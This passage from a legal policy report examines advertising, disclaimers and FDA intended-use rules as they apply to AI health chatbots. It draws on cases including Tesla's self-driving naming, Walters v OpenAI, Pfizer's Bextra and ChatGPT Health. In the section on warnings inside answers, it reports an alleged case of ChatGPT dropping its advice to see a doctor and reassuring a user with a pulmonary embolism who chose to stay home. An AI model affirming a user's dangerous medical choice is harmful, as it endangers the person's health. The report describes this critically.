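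Tesla complied and also sued. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* (2026) describes a complaint dated 13 February, in which Tesla argues that the department never proved that anyone was confused and had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. The article also reports that Tesla's own polling expert found that the names at least partly confused about a third of buyers. That would be about double the 15% in the Firestone tyre case, though the Tesla figure, like Firestone's, is apparently raw. News outlets had reported no ruling on the suit by early December 2026.

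Tesla has done better against its customers. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian buyers sue as a class over the self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* explains that the buyers had not proved they all saw the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. They have asked the full court to reconsider. Chatbot users would face the same difficulty, since one may have seen a television commercial and another may have only seen the chatbot on a friend's phone. A regulator doesn't have to show that every customer saw the claim.

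How much of this carries over to AI is debatable. Few AI product names are as plainly false as "Full Self-Driving", because a chatbot's reliability on medical questions is a matter of degree, while a car either needs a driver or doesn't. The name ChatGPT Health, for example, claims little and is accurate in what it claims. Chatbots also aren't licensed, whereas Tesla acted within 60 days because its dealer licence was under threat. The case is strongest as a precedent for names that describe a job, such as "robot lawyer", when the small print says the product doesn't do that job.

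### The warning beside the chat box

Warnings have helped an AI developer in court at least once. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The chatbot invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

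Riehl had seen several warnings. In a court filing, OpenAI described a notice directly below the text box warning that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and terms that made users responsible for verifying its output. According to the order as quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, the chatbot had also told him that it couldn't open his link and had no information from the period of the lawsuit. Judge Cason concluded that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts" without trying to verify it.

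The judge had two further grounds, either of which would have ended the case. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted he had suffered no actual damages. Riehl had worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, concludes that the case was too weak to teach much, but notes that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, such lawsuits have no future.

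Cason had to decide how one well-informed reader understood one sentence about a third person. In an advertising case, the FTC would look at what a whole audience, including people who had never used a chatbot, took from the company's statements about its own product. Walters also lost because he couldn't show fault or harm, neither of which the FTC has to prove. Riehl saw the warnings before he read the false statement, but an advertisement influences people before they see the chat box.

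Even as a defamation ruling, *Walters v OpenAI* may not last. Tedone (2026) points out in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that it becomes harder to assume a reasonable user disbelieves AI as people come to trust it more. Developers' advertising is presumably one reason people trust it more.

A standing notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" is still worth having. Regular users see it often and close to the product, and it corrects the few people who think the answers are infallible. But parents who rely on Larkfield probably accept that it makes mistakes, as doctors do, and believe that it is good enough for the decision they are making. The notice doesn't contradict that belief. It has the same wording whether the question is about a fever or a birthday cake, so it doesn't show which answers to doubt.

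### Warnings inside the answer

A warning in the answer itself is best placed, since people see it when they decide what to do. It can also be more specific than any advertisement could be, for example "I can't rule out a clot from this description, and you need someone to examine you today." But the model has to produce the warning every time.

Scott Winters alleges in a lawsuit over his pulmonary embolism that disclaimers did not correct a misleading impression. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* summarises the New York Times's account. ChatGPT at first told Winters to see a physician, but he alleges that in later conversations it dropped that advice, suggested specific drug regimens, and told him during a dizzy spell to take it easy. When he mentioned that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, it replied that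 most people wouldn't understand recalibrating one's nervous system at home. He accuses OpenAI and Altman of negligence and of practising medicine without a licence. The Times thought the suit was the first of its kind to concern advice about a diagnosed condition.

If the allegations are true, the early warning did little to help Winters. A person whose chatbot says "see a doctor" on Monday and "this will pass" on Thursday may reasonably think it has learned more about the case since Monday.

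Medical disclaimers have been disappearing from AI answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, gave 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions) to successive generations of models and searched the answers for disclaimers. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models on the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 on the images.

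These figures are less alarming than they look. An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if the model acknowledged in some way that it was not qualified to give medical advice. Telling the user to see a doctor did not count, so plenty of the other 99% may have contained good advice. The researchers also looked only at the text of the answers, not at the standing notice beside the chat box. Even in 2022, nearly three-quarters of the answers had no disclaimer. On medical images, the more accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers, as one would hope if disclaimers reflected real uncertainty.

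The drop in disclaimers would also be consistent with companies trying to remove obstacles to use. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study. He thinks that dropping disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice, and so "it's increasing the usage". He offers no direct evidence of the companies' motives, but the effect on users is the same whatever the motive. When a company advertises a chatbot for health questions and the chatbot's answers contain fewer warnings, users get two messages that reinforce each other.

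### Terms of service

When the Times asked about the lawsuit, OpenAI replied that its terms say people should not use ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment. People accept those terms when they open an account but seldom read them. OpenAI also said that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care, which is a claim about the product and should be assessed on the evidence.

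Terms of service can matter in a private lawsuit, as OpenAI's clauses on warranties and arbitration would. They barely change the net impression of an advertisement, because they are long, written by lawyers, and nowhere near the claim, and so fail every part of the clear-and-conspicuous standard. Corpay's terms were worse, since for several years the company mailed them to customers on paper after they had signed up. OpenAI's are a click away, which makes them easier to find but no more likely to influence anyone who sees a commercial.

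The FTC took the same position in its July 2026 proposal on AI accuracy. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the FTC would not let a company bury a disclaimer in its terms, and would call for more persistent and prominent disclosure the further the truth is from what people reasonably expect. Usage policies, including the one OpenAI revised in October 2025, have the same weakness as buried disclaimers.

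Terms can even count against the company that wrote them. If OpenAI tells users in its terms not to rely on ChatGPT for diagnosis, it knows that some of them might. A regulator could then ask why the company put that warning in its terms but put the story of Ayrin Santoso's mother, whom the chatbot steered to hospital, in its report.

### Whether warnings change what people do

OpenAI told the Georgia court that there was "near universal consensus" that responsible use of AI includes checking its output, but few people seem to do so. For its *AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic analysed 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January and found users checking facts in about 9% of them. The rate was 3.7 percentage points lower when Claude had produced something finished, such as a document or an app.

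The FTC's "over 90%" figure probably comes from that 9%, but the 9% is a share of conversations, so it doesn't show that nine in ten users never check anything. Many conversations contain nothing worth checking, such as a request for a poem. Anthropic also sees only what people type, so it would miss someone who reads an answer about a drug and then phones a pharmacist. Even so, a legal defence that assumes users verify the answers needs better evidence than a consensus that they should.

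People are also poor judges of which medical answers need checking. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Some came from doctors on an online health platform and others from a language model. Physicians had rated the model's answers as high or low in accuracy. The participants couldn't reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They found the model's inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as the doctors', and many said they would follow the inaccurate advice.

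Prominent labels seem to lower trust in an AI's answers somewhat. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people the same medical advice and varied only its stated source. People who thought an AI had been involved, even alongside a physician, rated the advice as less reliable and were less willing to follow it. But ChatGPT's users already know they are talking to an AI and have chosen to ask it, so reminding them would probably have less effect than the labels did in the experiment.

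The wording of a disclaimer matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person, with phrases like the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A warning attached to a particular doubtful answer can therefore improve decisions, at least in an experiment where participants are not making decisions about their own illnesses.

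Blanket warnings do less well. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a fixed disclaimer and two other ways of discouraging overreliance on AI. The 400 participants worked on logic problems from the US law school entrance test and estimated quantities in pictures. The interventions made people rely less on wrong advice, but generally didn't make them better at telling it from right advice, so they also relied less on some correct answers.

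Constant caution in medical conversations can lead people to discount urgent advice. EMARKETER recommends keeping disclaimers visible throughout every health conversation and training models to be overly cautious about symptoms. If ChatGPT had told Santoso to take her mother to hospital under the same warning it attached to every question about a sore knee, she might have discounted that advice.

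## How off-label promotion of drugs and devices is policed

Under ordinary advertising law, the seller decides whether its evidence is good enough, and a regulator may check later. For drugs and many medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence for a use before the seller may promote it, and a disclaimer can't replace that review. Off-label promotion means promoting an approved product for a use the FDA hasn't approved. Drug companies have paid billions of dollars over it, partly for messages they only implied.

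### From approval to misbranding

According to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*, a drug company must specify each intended use when it applies to the FDA. If the agency agrees that the drug is safe and effective for those uses, it approves a label that lists them, along with doses and warnings. Review is looser for devices. Many reach the market because they closely resemble a device already on sale, and the FDA exempts some simple ones from review.

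Doctors may prescribe drugs in ways the label doesn't cover, such as treating nerve pain with an epilepsy drug or giving a child a drug tested only in adults. The FDA generally leaves such decisions to them, and Congress has written that position into law for devices, as the agency notes in the Federal Register (2021).

Sellers are not free to promote drugs and devices for off-label uses, although the statute never mentions such promotion. Prosecutors build their cases by combining two rules. One concerns intended use, meaning the use for which a seller objectively intends its product. If a company's sales staff urge surgeons to give patients an arthritis drug after operations, their urging is evidence that the company also intends the drug for surgical pain.

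The other rule requires a drug's labelling to give adequate directions for every intended use. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Drugs; adequate directions for use* defines these as directions that let a layman use the drug safely. Prescription drugs can't meet that standard because patients need a doctor to use them safely, so the FDA exempts them. But the exemption, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *New drugs or new animal drugs*, covers only the uses in the approved application. The arthritis drug's maker also intends it for surgical pain, a use for which it has no adequate directions, so the drug is legally misbranded.

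The company can't solve the problem by writing the missing directions, because adding a use to the label also needs FDA approval. Shipping a misbranded drug across state lines is a federal crime under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a misdemeanour even if nobody meant to deceive and a felony if somebody did. The Washington Legal Foundation (2022), a pro-business group that has long fought these rules, explains that the same reasoning covers devices, which may also count as "adulterated" under the law.

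Much of the cost to companies comes from a second statute, the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who causes the government to pay a false bill. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurers for older and poorer Americans, generally cover a drug only for its approved uses and for others that certain medical reference works support. If a company persuades doctors to prescribe it for anything else, the government may pay for prescriptions it doesn't cover, and the company can owe three times the loss plus a penalty for each claim. Employees who know of the scheme can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. FDA Law Blog's *A Deep Dive Into the Second Circuit's Caronia Decision* (2012) attributes many of the known investigations to such whistleblowers, whose suits depend on an underlying violation of the drug law.

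### What counts as evidence of intent

21 CFR 201.128 defines intended use for drugs, and the nearly identical 21 CFR 801.4 defines it for devices. The device regulation, *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), defines it as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Regulators can infer that intent from what these people say, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which they distribute it, even if the seller denies having it.

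Sellers can reveal their intent without making a medical claim. The FDA's examples in the Federal Register include a device named "CardioCalm" and an ultrasound device called a "massager", though ultrasound doesn't massage anything. When someone sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park of a rock concert, customers could tell from the setting what the gas was for, without needing a label. A jury convicted the owner and staff of a Minnesota shop that sold synthetic marijuana as incense, even though it was marked "not for human consumption". In an earlier case about imitation cocaine, a federal appeals court had held that "self-serving labels" can't hide a seller's real purpose.

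Claims matter most when the product has no obvious medical effect. Honey is a food, but one seller made it legally a drug by promoting it as a cure-all.

Some companies asked the FDA to consider only promotional claims. The agency refused, quoting a dissent in a tobacco case in which four Supreme Court justices pointed out that the Act "does not use the word 'claimed'; it uses the word 'intended'". The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re FDA Amendments to Intended Uses Regulations* objects that the agency could then treat almost any statement a manufacturer makes about its product as implicit promotion. The objection has some force, since a company can't know in advance which remark, combined with which sales visit, will persuade a prosecutor.

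### Why knowledge alone is not enough

Drug companies usually know about off-label use because they can buy data on what doctors prescribe. Until 2021, the regulations included a sentence requiring a manufacturer that knew of such a use to provide labelling for it. Read literally, this meant a company could break the law if it learned of an off-label use from its own sales data and did not provide labelling for it.

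The FDA tried to fix the wording with a January 2017 rule, which never took effect because industry objected to other parts of it. The agency proposed a new version in 2020 and finalized it in August 2021. Under the amended rules, the FDA won't regard a firm as intending an unapproved use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers prescribe or use the product that way. King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Intended Use Regulations* includes the same proviso in its markup of the old drug rule.

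Companies asked the FDA to delete the word "solely", but it declined. A company's knowledge of off-label use can therefore still count as evidence of intent alongside other evidence, such as repeated sales visits to doctors whose patients fall outside the approved group. However, if a company learns of a risky off-label use and sends doctors specific safety warnings about it, the FDA doesn't treat those warnings as evidence of intent. Doing so would punish companies for being careful.

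The proviso covers use by health care providers, not by customers treating themselves. A firm can rely on it only if its product may already be lawfully sold for at least one medical use.

### Pfizer and Bextra

Bextra was a painkiller from the same family as Vioxx. In November 2001 the FDA approved it at 10 mg a day for arthritis and at 20 mg twice a day for menstrual pain. The agency refused to approve it for acute pain, including surgical pain, because a study of heart bypass patients had found too many cardiovascular events among those who took it.

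FDA's *Proposal to Debar*, a letter to regional sales manager Mary Holloway, describes what happened next. Holloway, who supervised about 100 people at a company the letter calls "Pharmco", received a copy of the FDA's refusal letter and asked other managers not to show it to the sales representatives. Her staff then promoted Bextra for surgical pain. They told doctors that it had no cardiovascular risks and was safer than Vioxx, though nobody had directly compared the two drugs for Bextra's approved uses. They also promoted it for preventing blood clots around surgery, a use she knew no studies supported.

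Those were express claims, and many of them were false. Other messages were implied. The Alaska Department of Law's *Attorney General Talis Colberg Files Judgment Against Pfizer Inc* (2008) reports the states' allegation that Pfizer gave hundreds of thousands of high-dose samples to specialists who had no approved use for that dose. An orthopaedic surgeon who receives free 20 mg tablets will assume that they suit orthopaedic patients, even if the sales representative never mentions surgery. The states also alleged that Pfizer distributed hundreds of thousands of copies of a favourable study without the unfavourable one behind the FDA's refusal. Each copy may have been accurate, but a doctor who read only that study would get a false picture of the evidence.

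Sales staff also drafted standing orders, the routine instructions that hospital staff follow without asking a doctor. A nurse who found Bextra in one would have assumed that someone independent had checked it. According to CBS News' *Document Shows Rogue Bextra Operation Inside Pfizer*, prosecutors alleged that Holloway had medical letters sent to doctors who preferred Vioxx, as if the doctors had asked Pfizer a question. The pretence was useful because companies have more freedom when they answer a doctor's question than when they volunteer information.

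The states also objected to images and wording in advertisements that implied off-label uses. Parker Waichman's *Arizona Bextra Lawsuit Charges Pfizer*, a law firm's summary of a news report on one state's complaint, mentions a campaign for the "weekend warrior". A weekend sports injury causes acute pain, which the FDA had refused to approve Bextra to treat.

In October 2004 a second study of bypass patients found significantly more cardiovascular events among those who took Bextra or a related drug. Pfizer withdrew Bextra in April 2005. In 2008 it paid 33 states $60 million to settle claims over its off-label marketing of Bextra and its sister drug Celebrex, without admitting that the marketing was unlawful, as KFF Health News' *Pfizer Finalizes $60M Settlement With States Over Off-Label Marketing of COX-2 Inhibitors* reports.

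In September 2009 the Justice Department announced a $2.3 billion settlement with Pfizer. A Pfizer subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn, agreed to plead guilty to a felony, pay a fine of $1.195 billion and forfeit $105 million. Pfizer also paid $1 billion under the False Claims Act, about half of it for Bextra and the rest for three other drugs and for alleged kickbacks to health care professionals. Including the fine and forfeiture, Bextra cost the company about $1.8 billion. Pfizer (2009) denied all the civil allegations except some improper promotion of the antibiotic Zyvox.

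Six whistleblowers shared more than $102 million. Holloway pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received a $75,000 fine and two years' probation, according to Fierce Biotech's *Pharmaceutical Company Manager Sentenced for Off-Label Marketing*.

The penalties were enormous, but it isn't clear that they deterred anyone. Los Angeles Times' *Officials* cites officials and legal experts who expected some companies to keep taking the risk, because off-label sales earn far more than the fines cost. Pfizer's record supports that expectation. Mike Loucks, a federal prosecutor, complained that the company had been breaking the law while it was in his office negotiating over similar crimes by Warner-Lambert, which it had recently bought. Three years later, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion, partly for promoting the antidepressant Paxil for children. It had helped publish a journal article reporting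 that the drug worked in young patients, though the trial had not shown this.

### When the promotion is true

The government's case over Bextra was easier because the sales staff lied. Courts have had more trouble with accurate off-label promotion, because the First Amendment gives truthful commercial speech some protection and doctors may lawfully prescribe off-label. That makes it harder to justify stopping the company that knows the drug best from telling doctors about these uses.

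Alfred Caronia, a sales representative, promoted the narcolepsy drug Xyrem for other conditions, and a doctor working with the government recorded him. At trial, prosecutors didn't argue that his statements were false, and they often treated the promotion itself as the crime. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, overturned his conviction by two votes to one. It held that the misbranding provisions don't criminalise truthful off-label promotion of an approved drug, because the First Amendment wouldn't allow that. The majority suggested that the government could instead require disclaimers or limit off-label prescribing.

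In what the Federal Bar Association (2013) calls a "strong" dissent, Judge Debra Ann Livingston argued that Caronia's words were merely evidence of what he intended the drug for, and that courts routinely use people's words as evidence of intent. A company's explanation of what its product does is often the best evidence of what it is selling the product for. She feared that companies could avoid the approval system if courts couldn't use such explanations.

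Lawyers for drug companies welcomed the ruling but saw its limits. Bexis (2012), who writes for them, warned that truthful off-label promotion had not become legal in New York. One man had won an appeal, and the court had not ordered the FDA or the Justice Department to stop doing anything.

In *Amarin v. FDA* (2015), the drug company Amarin sued the FDA before the government could prosecute it. Amarin sold Vascepa, a purified fish oil that the FDA had approved for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a fat in the blood. It had also run a successful trial in people with moderately high levels, but the FDA wouldn't approve that use because other research had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevented heart attacks. Amarin wanted to tell doctors about the trial, with caveats. A federal judge in Manhattan ruled that it could, and that the government couldn't base a misbranding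 case on truthful speech alone. He went through the proposed wording with both sides almost line by line. The FDA settled in 2016 and agreed to be bound by the ruling in its dealings with Amarin.

*Amarin* was a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge, and the FDA thinks he read *Caronia* too broadly. The agency points out in the Federal Register that the New York appeals court later confirmed that *Caronia* left prosecutors free to use promotional speech as evidence of intended use. In 2023 the appeals court in Boston upheld misdemeanour convictions of two executives of the device maker Acclarent. The FDA had cleared the company's sinus implant for use with saline, but the company had sold it to deliver a steroid. A company that speaks truthfully about an unapproved use therefore still faces legal risk, though less than it did before 2012.

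### The 2025 guidance on scientific information

In January 2025 the FDA published final guidance on how companies may give health care providers scientific information about unapproved uses of their products. If a company follows the recommendations, the agency doesn't intend to treat the communication, on its own, as evidence of a new intended use.

The conditions are detailed:

- The audience must be professionals who make prescribing or treatment decisions for individual patients. The policy doesn't cover patients or the general public.
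- The information must come from published sources, such as journal articles, textbooks and clinical guidelines, and the studies behind it must be scientifically sound. A company may prepare its own presentation of an article if it supplies the article too.
- The company must state that the FDA hasn't approved the use and that its safety and effectiveness are not established. It must also disclose the approved uses, the serious risks relevant to the unapproved use, and any financial ties between the authors and the company.
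- If other studies reached different conclusions, the company must reveal that.
- The company must keep this material separate from its ordinary promotion, and must not use celebrity endorsements, gifts or emotional appeals that have nothing to do with the science.

Pfizer's distribution of the favourable Bextra study would have failed on several of these points. The judgment Pfizer accepted in 2008 is stricter on one of them. If the FDA has refused to approve a use, Pfizer must disclose the refusal and the reason when it distributes information about that use.

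Guidance doesn't bind the FDA, and a company that departs from it hasn't necessarily broken the law. Critics still object to conditions on truthful speech. But the FDA has effectively conceded that doctors benefit from hearing about unapproved uses, and now mostly regulates how they hear about them.

### Fair balance

A prescription drug advertisement can also break the law while promoting only approved uses. Under 21 CFR 202.1, it must present a "fair balance" between the drug's effectiveness and its side effects and contraindications (conditions in which people shouldn't take it). Regulators consider layout as well as content, so a company can't print the benefits in large type and hide the risks in a dense paragraph. A television advertisement must state the major risks aloud and, since 2024, show them as text at the same time.

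A drug company has to mention the main risks every time it mentions a benefit. The Pink Sheet's *Pfizer's Celebrex, Bextra Ads Strike Wrong Chord With FDA* (2005) refers to a separate FDA complaint about a print advertisement for the antidepressant Zoloft, which left out the risk of suicidal behaviour. The FTC's disclosure rule is narrower and generally requires a seller to add a qualification only where the advertisement would otherwise mislead.

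Reminder advertisements, which name a drug but not what it does, needn't list its risks. Pfizer used one for Celebrex, an arthritis drug, in which a guitarist played "the long version" of a song thanks to the drug. The FDA objected, according to the Pink Sheet. Although nobody in the ad mentions joints, suggesting that an arthritis drug helps a guitarist play longer is a claim about its benefits.

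Advertisements for most medical devices do not have to include a short statement of uses and risks. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires one only for "restricted" devices, and the FTC polices advertising for the rest under its general deception standard. The European Union is stricter than the United States on drugs because it bans advertising prescription medicines to the public.

### Reasons for and against the restriction

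The main argument for the restriction is that companies have more reason to test additional uses if they need evidence before they can advertise them. A large trial is expensive and may fail, so a company that could win approval for one narrow use and then advertise ten others would have little reason to test the ten. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington described the approval rules in similar terms, writing that they don't ban accurate claims but require manufacturers "to substantiate such claims".

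Weak evidence often misleads. In 2017 the FDA published 22 case studies of products that had promising mid-stage results which a larger trial did not confirm. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that 21% of American prescriptions for a sample of common drugs were off-label, and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support. Their estimate doesn't show that promotion caused these prescriptions, but it shows how much off-label use goes untested even under the current rules. Bextra is the clearest example of harm, because a later study confirmed the danger that had led the FDA to refuse approval for the off-label use.

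Requiring claims to be true also isn't enough to protect people. The FDA cites a clinic operator who injected liquid silicone into people to enlarge their buttocks. His claim that it would enlarge them may have been true, but the injections can kill.

Critics answer that the rule keeps useful knowledge from doctors. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that off-label use is common and can become the standard of care. The label often lags behind the science, particularly for old drugs, because a company that no longer has a patent won't pay for a trial that would benefit its competitors equally. In those cases the restriction doesn't preserve any incentive to run trials.

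Eguale and colleagues, who followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec, reported in 2016 that off-label prescriptions caused more adverse events than approved uses. The excess came from uses without strong scientific support, while off-label uses with strong evidence were about as safe as approved ones. The label is therefore a fairly crude test of whether a prescription is sensible, and a rule that silences sellers regardless of the evidence will stop some good advice along with the bad.

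Vascepa's later history supports arguments on both sides. Amarin had started a trial of more than 8,000 people, and in 2018 it reported a 25% reduction in the relative risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The FDA approved the drug for that purpose the following year. Critics can say that the cautious message the FDA had tried to stop was pointing doctors in the right direction. Defenders can reply that nobody knew this until Amarin finished the trial, and that the company had a reason to pay for it because approval for the wider use was so valuable. Some cardiologists also think the mineral oil in the placebo made the drug look better than it is, a possible problem that truthful statements from a sales representative would not have revealed.

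Four features of off-label regulation are relevant to general-purpose AI. Regulators approve products for specific uses, and they treat promotion and design as evidence of intended use. A company's knowledge that people use its product in an unapproved way isn't enough on its own to show that the company intends that use. The rules also treat professionals and the public differently.

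## How intended-use rules apply to general-purpose chatbots

A chatbot that its maker promotes for diagnosing or treating illness may be a medical device, in which case the FDA's rules on intended use apply to it directly. OpenAI's launch of a version of ChatGPT for health in January 2026 raised the question of whether those rules apply directly to it. Most uses of chatbots are not medical, though, and for those the law on off-label promotion offers at most an analogy.

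### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI described ChatGPT Health as a separate space inside ChatGPT where people connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health for the chatbot to use in its answers. The company invited people to use it to understand recent test results, prepare for doctor's appointments, get advice on diet and exercise, and compare insurance plans. Its sample questions included "How's my cholesterol trending?" A connected Weight Watchers app offers meal ideas for people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. If someone starts a health conversation elsewhere in ChatGPT, the chatbot suggests moving it to Health.

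OpenAI also stated that the product was not for diagnosis or treatment. It came closer to legal language in the small print quoted in Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions*, where it denied intending the product for diagnosing or treating "any health condition". Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is, among other things, an article intended for diagnosing disease or for its "cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention". Whoever wrote the small print presumably had that definition in mind, but the statute's list is longer. According to Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?*, the marketing material showed people asking ChatGPT Health for ways to relieve symptoms, and relieving a symptom sounds a lot like mitigation.

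The FDA can also infer intent from a product's design, so how OpenAI says it built the model matters. More than 260 physicians gave feedback on the model's answers over 600,000 times, which shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". OpenAI tests the model on its own benchmark, HealthBench, where physicians' criteria reward appropriate escalation of care. Deciding how soon someone needs a doctor is triage. A company that trains and tests a model for triage will struggle to argue that it doesn't intend people to use it for triage, even though a model that never sent anyone to a doctor would be far more dangerous.

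### The argument that it is a device

Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, and Alex Peile, a Harvard law student, think the FDA should already be regulating the product. In the center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, they start from the rule that a seller's description of a product's intended use doesn't alone determine that use. The FDA may also consider the product's design, the circumstances of its distribution and, on their account, what the seller knows about how customers use it.

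Some argue that if OpenAI hasn't built guardrails to stop people from using ChatGPT Health for diagnosis, their absence is part of the design and shows that OpenAI intends this use. They assume people will ask it about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor. One diagnostic function is enough to bring the product under the FDA's authority, even if its other functions only encourage a healthy lifestyle.

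Martin and Peile are right that one medical function is enough to bring a general-purpose chatbot under intended-use rules. They are less convincing when they infer diagnostic intent from missing guardrails, because search engines and medical encyclopaedias don't stop people from diagnosing themselves either, and few would conclude that Google intends its search box as a diagnostic tool. Their better argument is that ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to the user's own records, so people will treat an answer as a reading of their own case. They also complain that the advertising mentions no safeguards against misuse, although OpenAI's launch post describes training the model to refer people to clinicians.

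### The FDA's two guidance documents

The day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, the FDA reissued two documents on which health software it will regulate.

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. Congress removed such software from the device definition in 2016, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, and the FDA doesn't examine other wellness products if they are low risk. A seller may mention a disease if experts generally accept its link with lifestyle and the wording is modest, such as "may help living well with type 2 diabetes". OpenAI's picture of ChatGPT recommending a brisk walk after dinner falls well within this policy.

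A chatbot's explanation of someone's blood tests probably doesn't qualify as a general wellness use under the FDA's guidance. In a passage on products that use sensors, the FDA excludes any product whose advertising, interface or functions refer to diagnostic thresholds, recommend specific clinical action, or guide medical management. A product may tell users that seeing a professional could be helpful, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. A chatbot that tells a user that her cholesterol is above the recommended range, and that she should ask her doctor about statins, would go well past those limits. However, the FDA wrote the limits for sensors, so they cover chatbots only by extension, and none of the guidance's nine worked examples is a chatbot.

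The second document, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency revised again on 29 January, explains another exclusion that Congress created in 2016. Software that advises health care professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
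- It gives recommendations to a professional without replacing the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation.

ChatGPT Health can't meet the last two conditions, because its users are patients. The FDA states that software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". The product would also fail the first condition if someone uploaded a photograph of a rash, because the FDA counts an ordinary photograph as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. This FDA document supports Martin and Peile's argument better than anything they cited.

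But the FDA often chooses not to regulate devices. In the same passage, it promises to follow its existing policies on software for patients. Under one of these, first issued in 2013 for mobile apps, the agency doesn't intend to regulate symptom checkers that take a checklist of common symptoms, list possible conditions, and advise when to consult a professional. Many people use ChatGPT in much the same way, although a long conversation informed by someone's medical records goes well beyond a checklist.

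Lawyers disagree about how much the January documents changed. *Digital Health Policy*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, treats them as addressing AI "chatbots" and relaxing the restrictions on wearables and other low-risk products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* gives a more cautious reading, which fits the text better. It lists wellness chatbots among the products whose legal position had become unclear, and describes the new wellness guidance as a partial answer that explains how the policy applies to wearables.

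OpenAI's strongest defence is therefore probably that the FDA has chosen not to regulate products like ChatGPT Health. The argument that ChatGPT Health isn't a device at all is weaker. Martin and Peile write that the agency "should be obligated" to act, but an outsider would find it very hard to make it do so. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review the FDA's decisions not to enforce the law. Death-row prisoners had sued because states were using approved drugs for an unapproved purpose, lethal injection.

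### WHOOP's disclaimers

In 2025, WHOOP, which sells fitness bands, offered Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that gave wearers a daily estimate of their blood pressure. The company told the FDA that this was a wellness feature, not a device, and attached disclaimers. The FDA replied in a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the seller calls it. The agency quoted WHOOP's promise of "medical-grade health & performance insights" and pointed to the feature's green, yellow and orange gauge, which showed users how they compared with a target range.

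The FDA considered the disclaimers "insufficient to outweigh" what the product did by design, and cited evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension anyway. The agency worried most that falsely low readings would reassure people with high blood pressure, who might then delay treatment and later have a stroke. A chatbot that wrongly tells people not to worry poses the same danger.

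In August 2025 WHOOP refused to switch off the blood pressure feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). Five months later the FDA changed its policy. Its new wellness guidance accepts wristbands that report blood pressure along with sleep and pulse, provided the maker has validated the blood pressure figures. *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*, from the law firm Blank Rome, calls this a step back from the position in the WHOOP warning letter. In June 2026 the agency closed the case with a letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026). The FDA cited the new guidance and unspecified changes that WHOOP had made to the product and its labelling, and said it didn't intend to enforce the device rules against the modified version.

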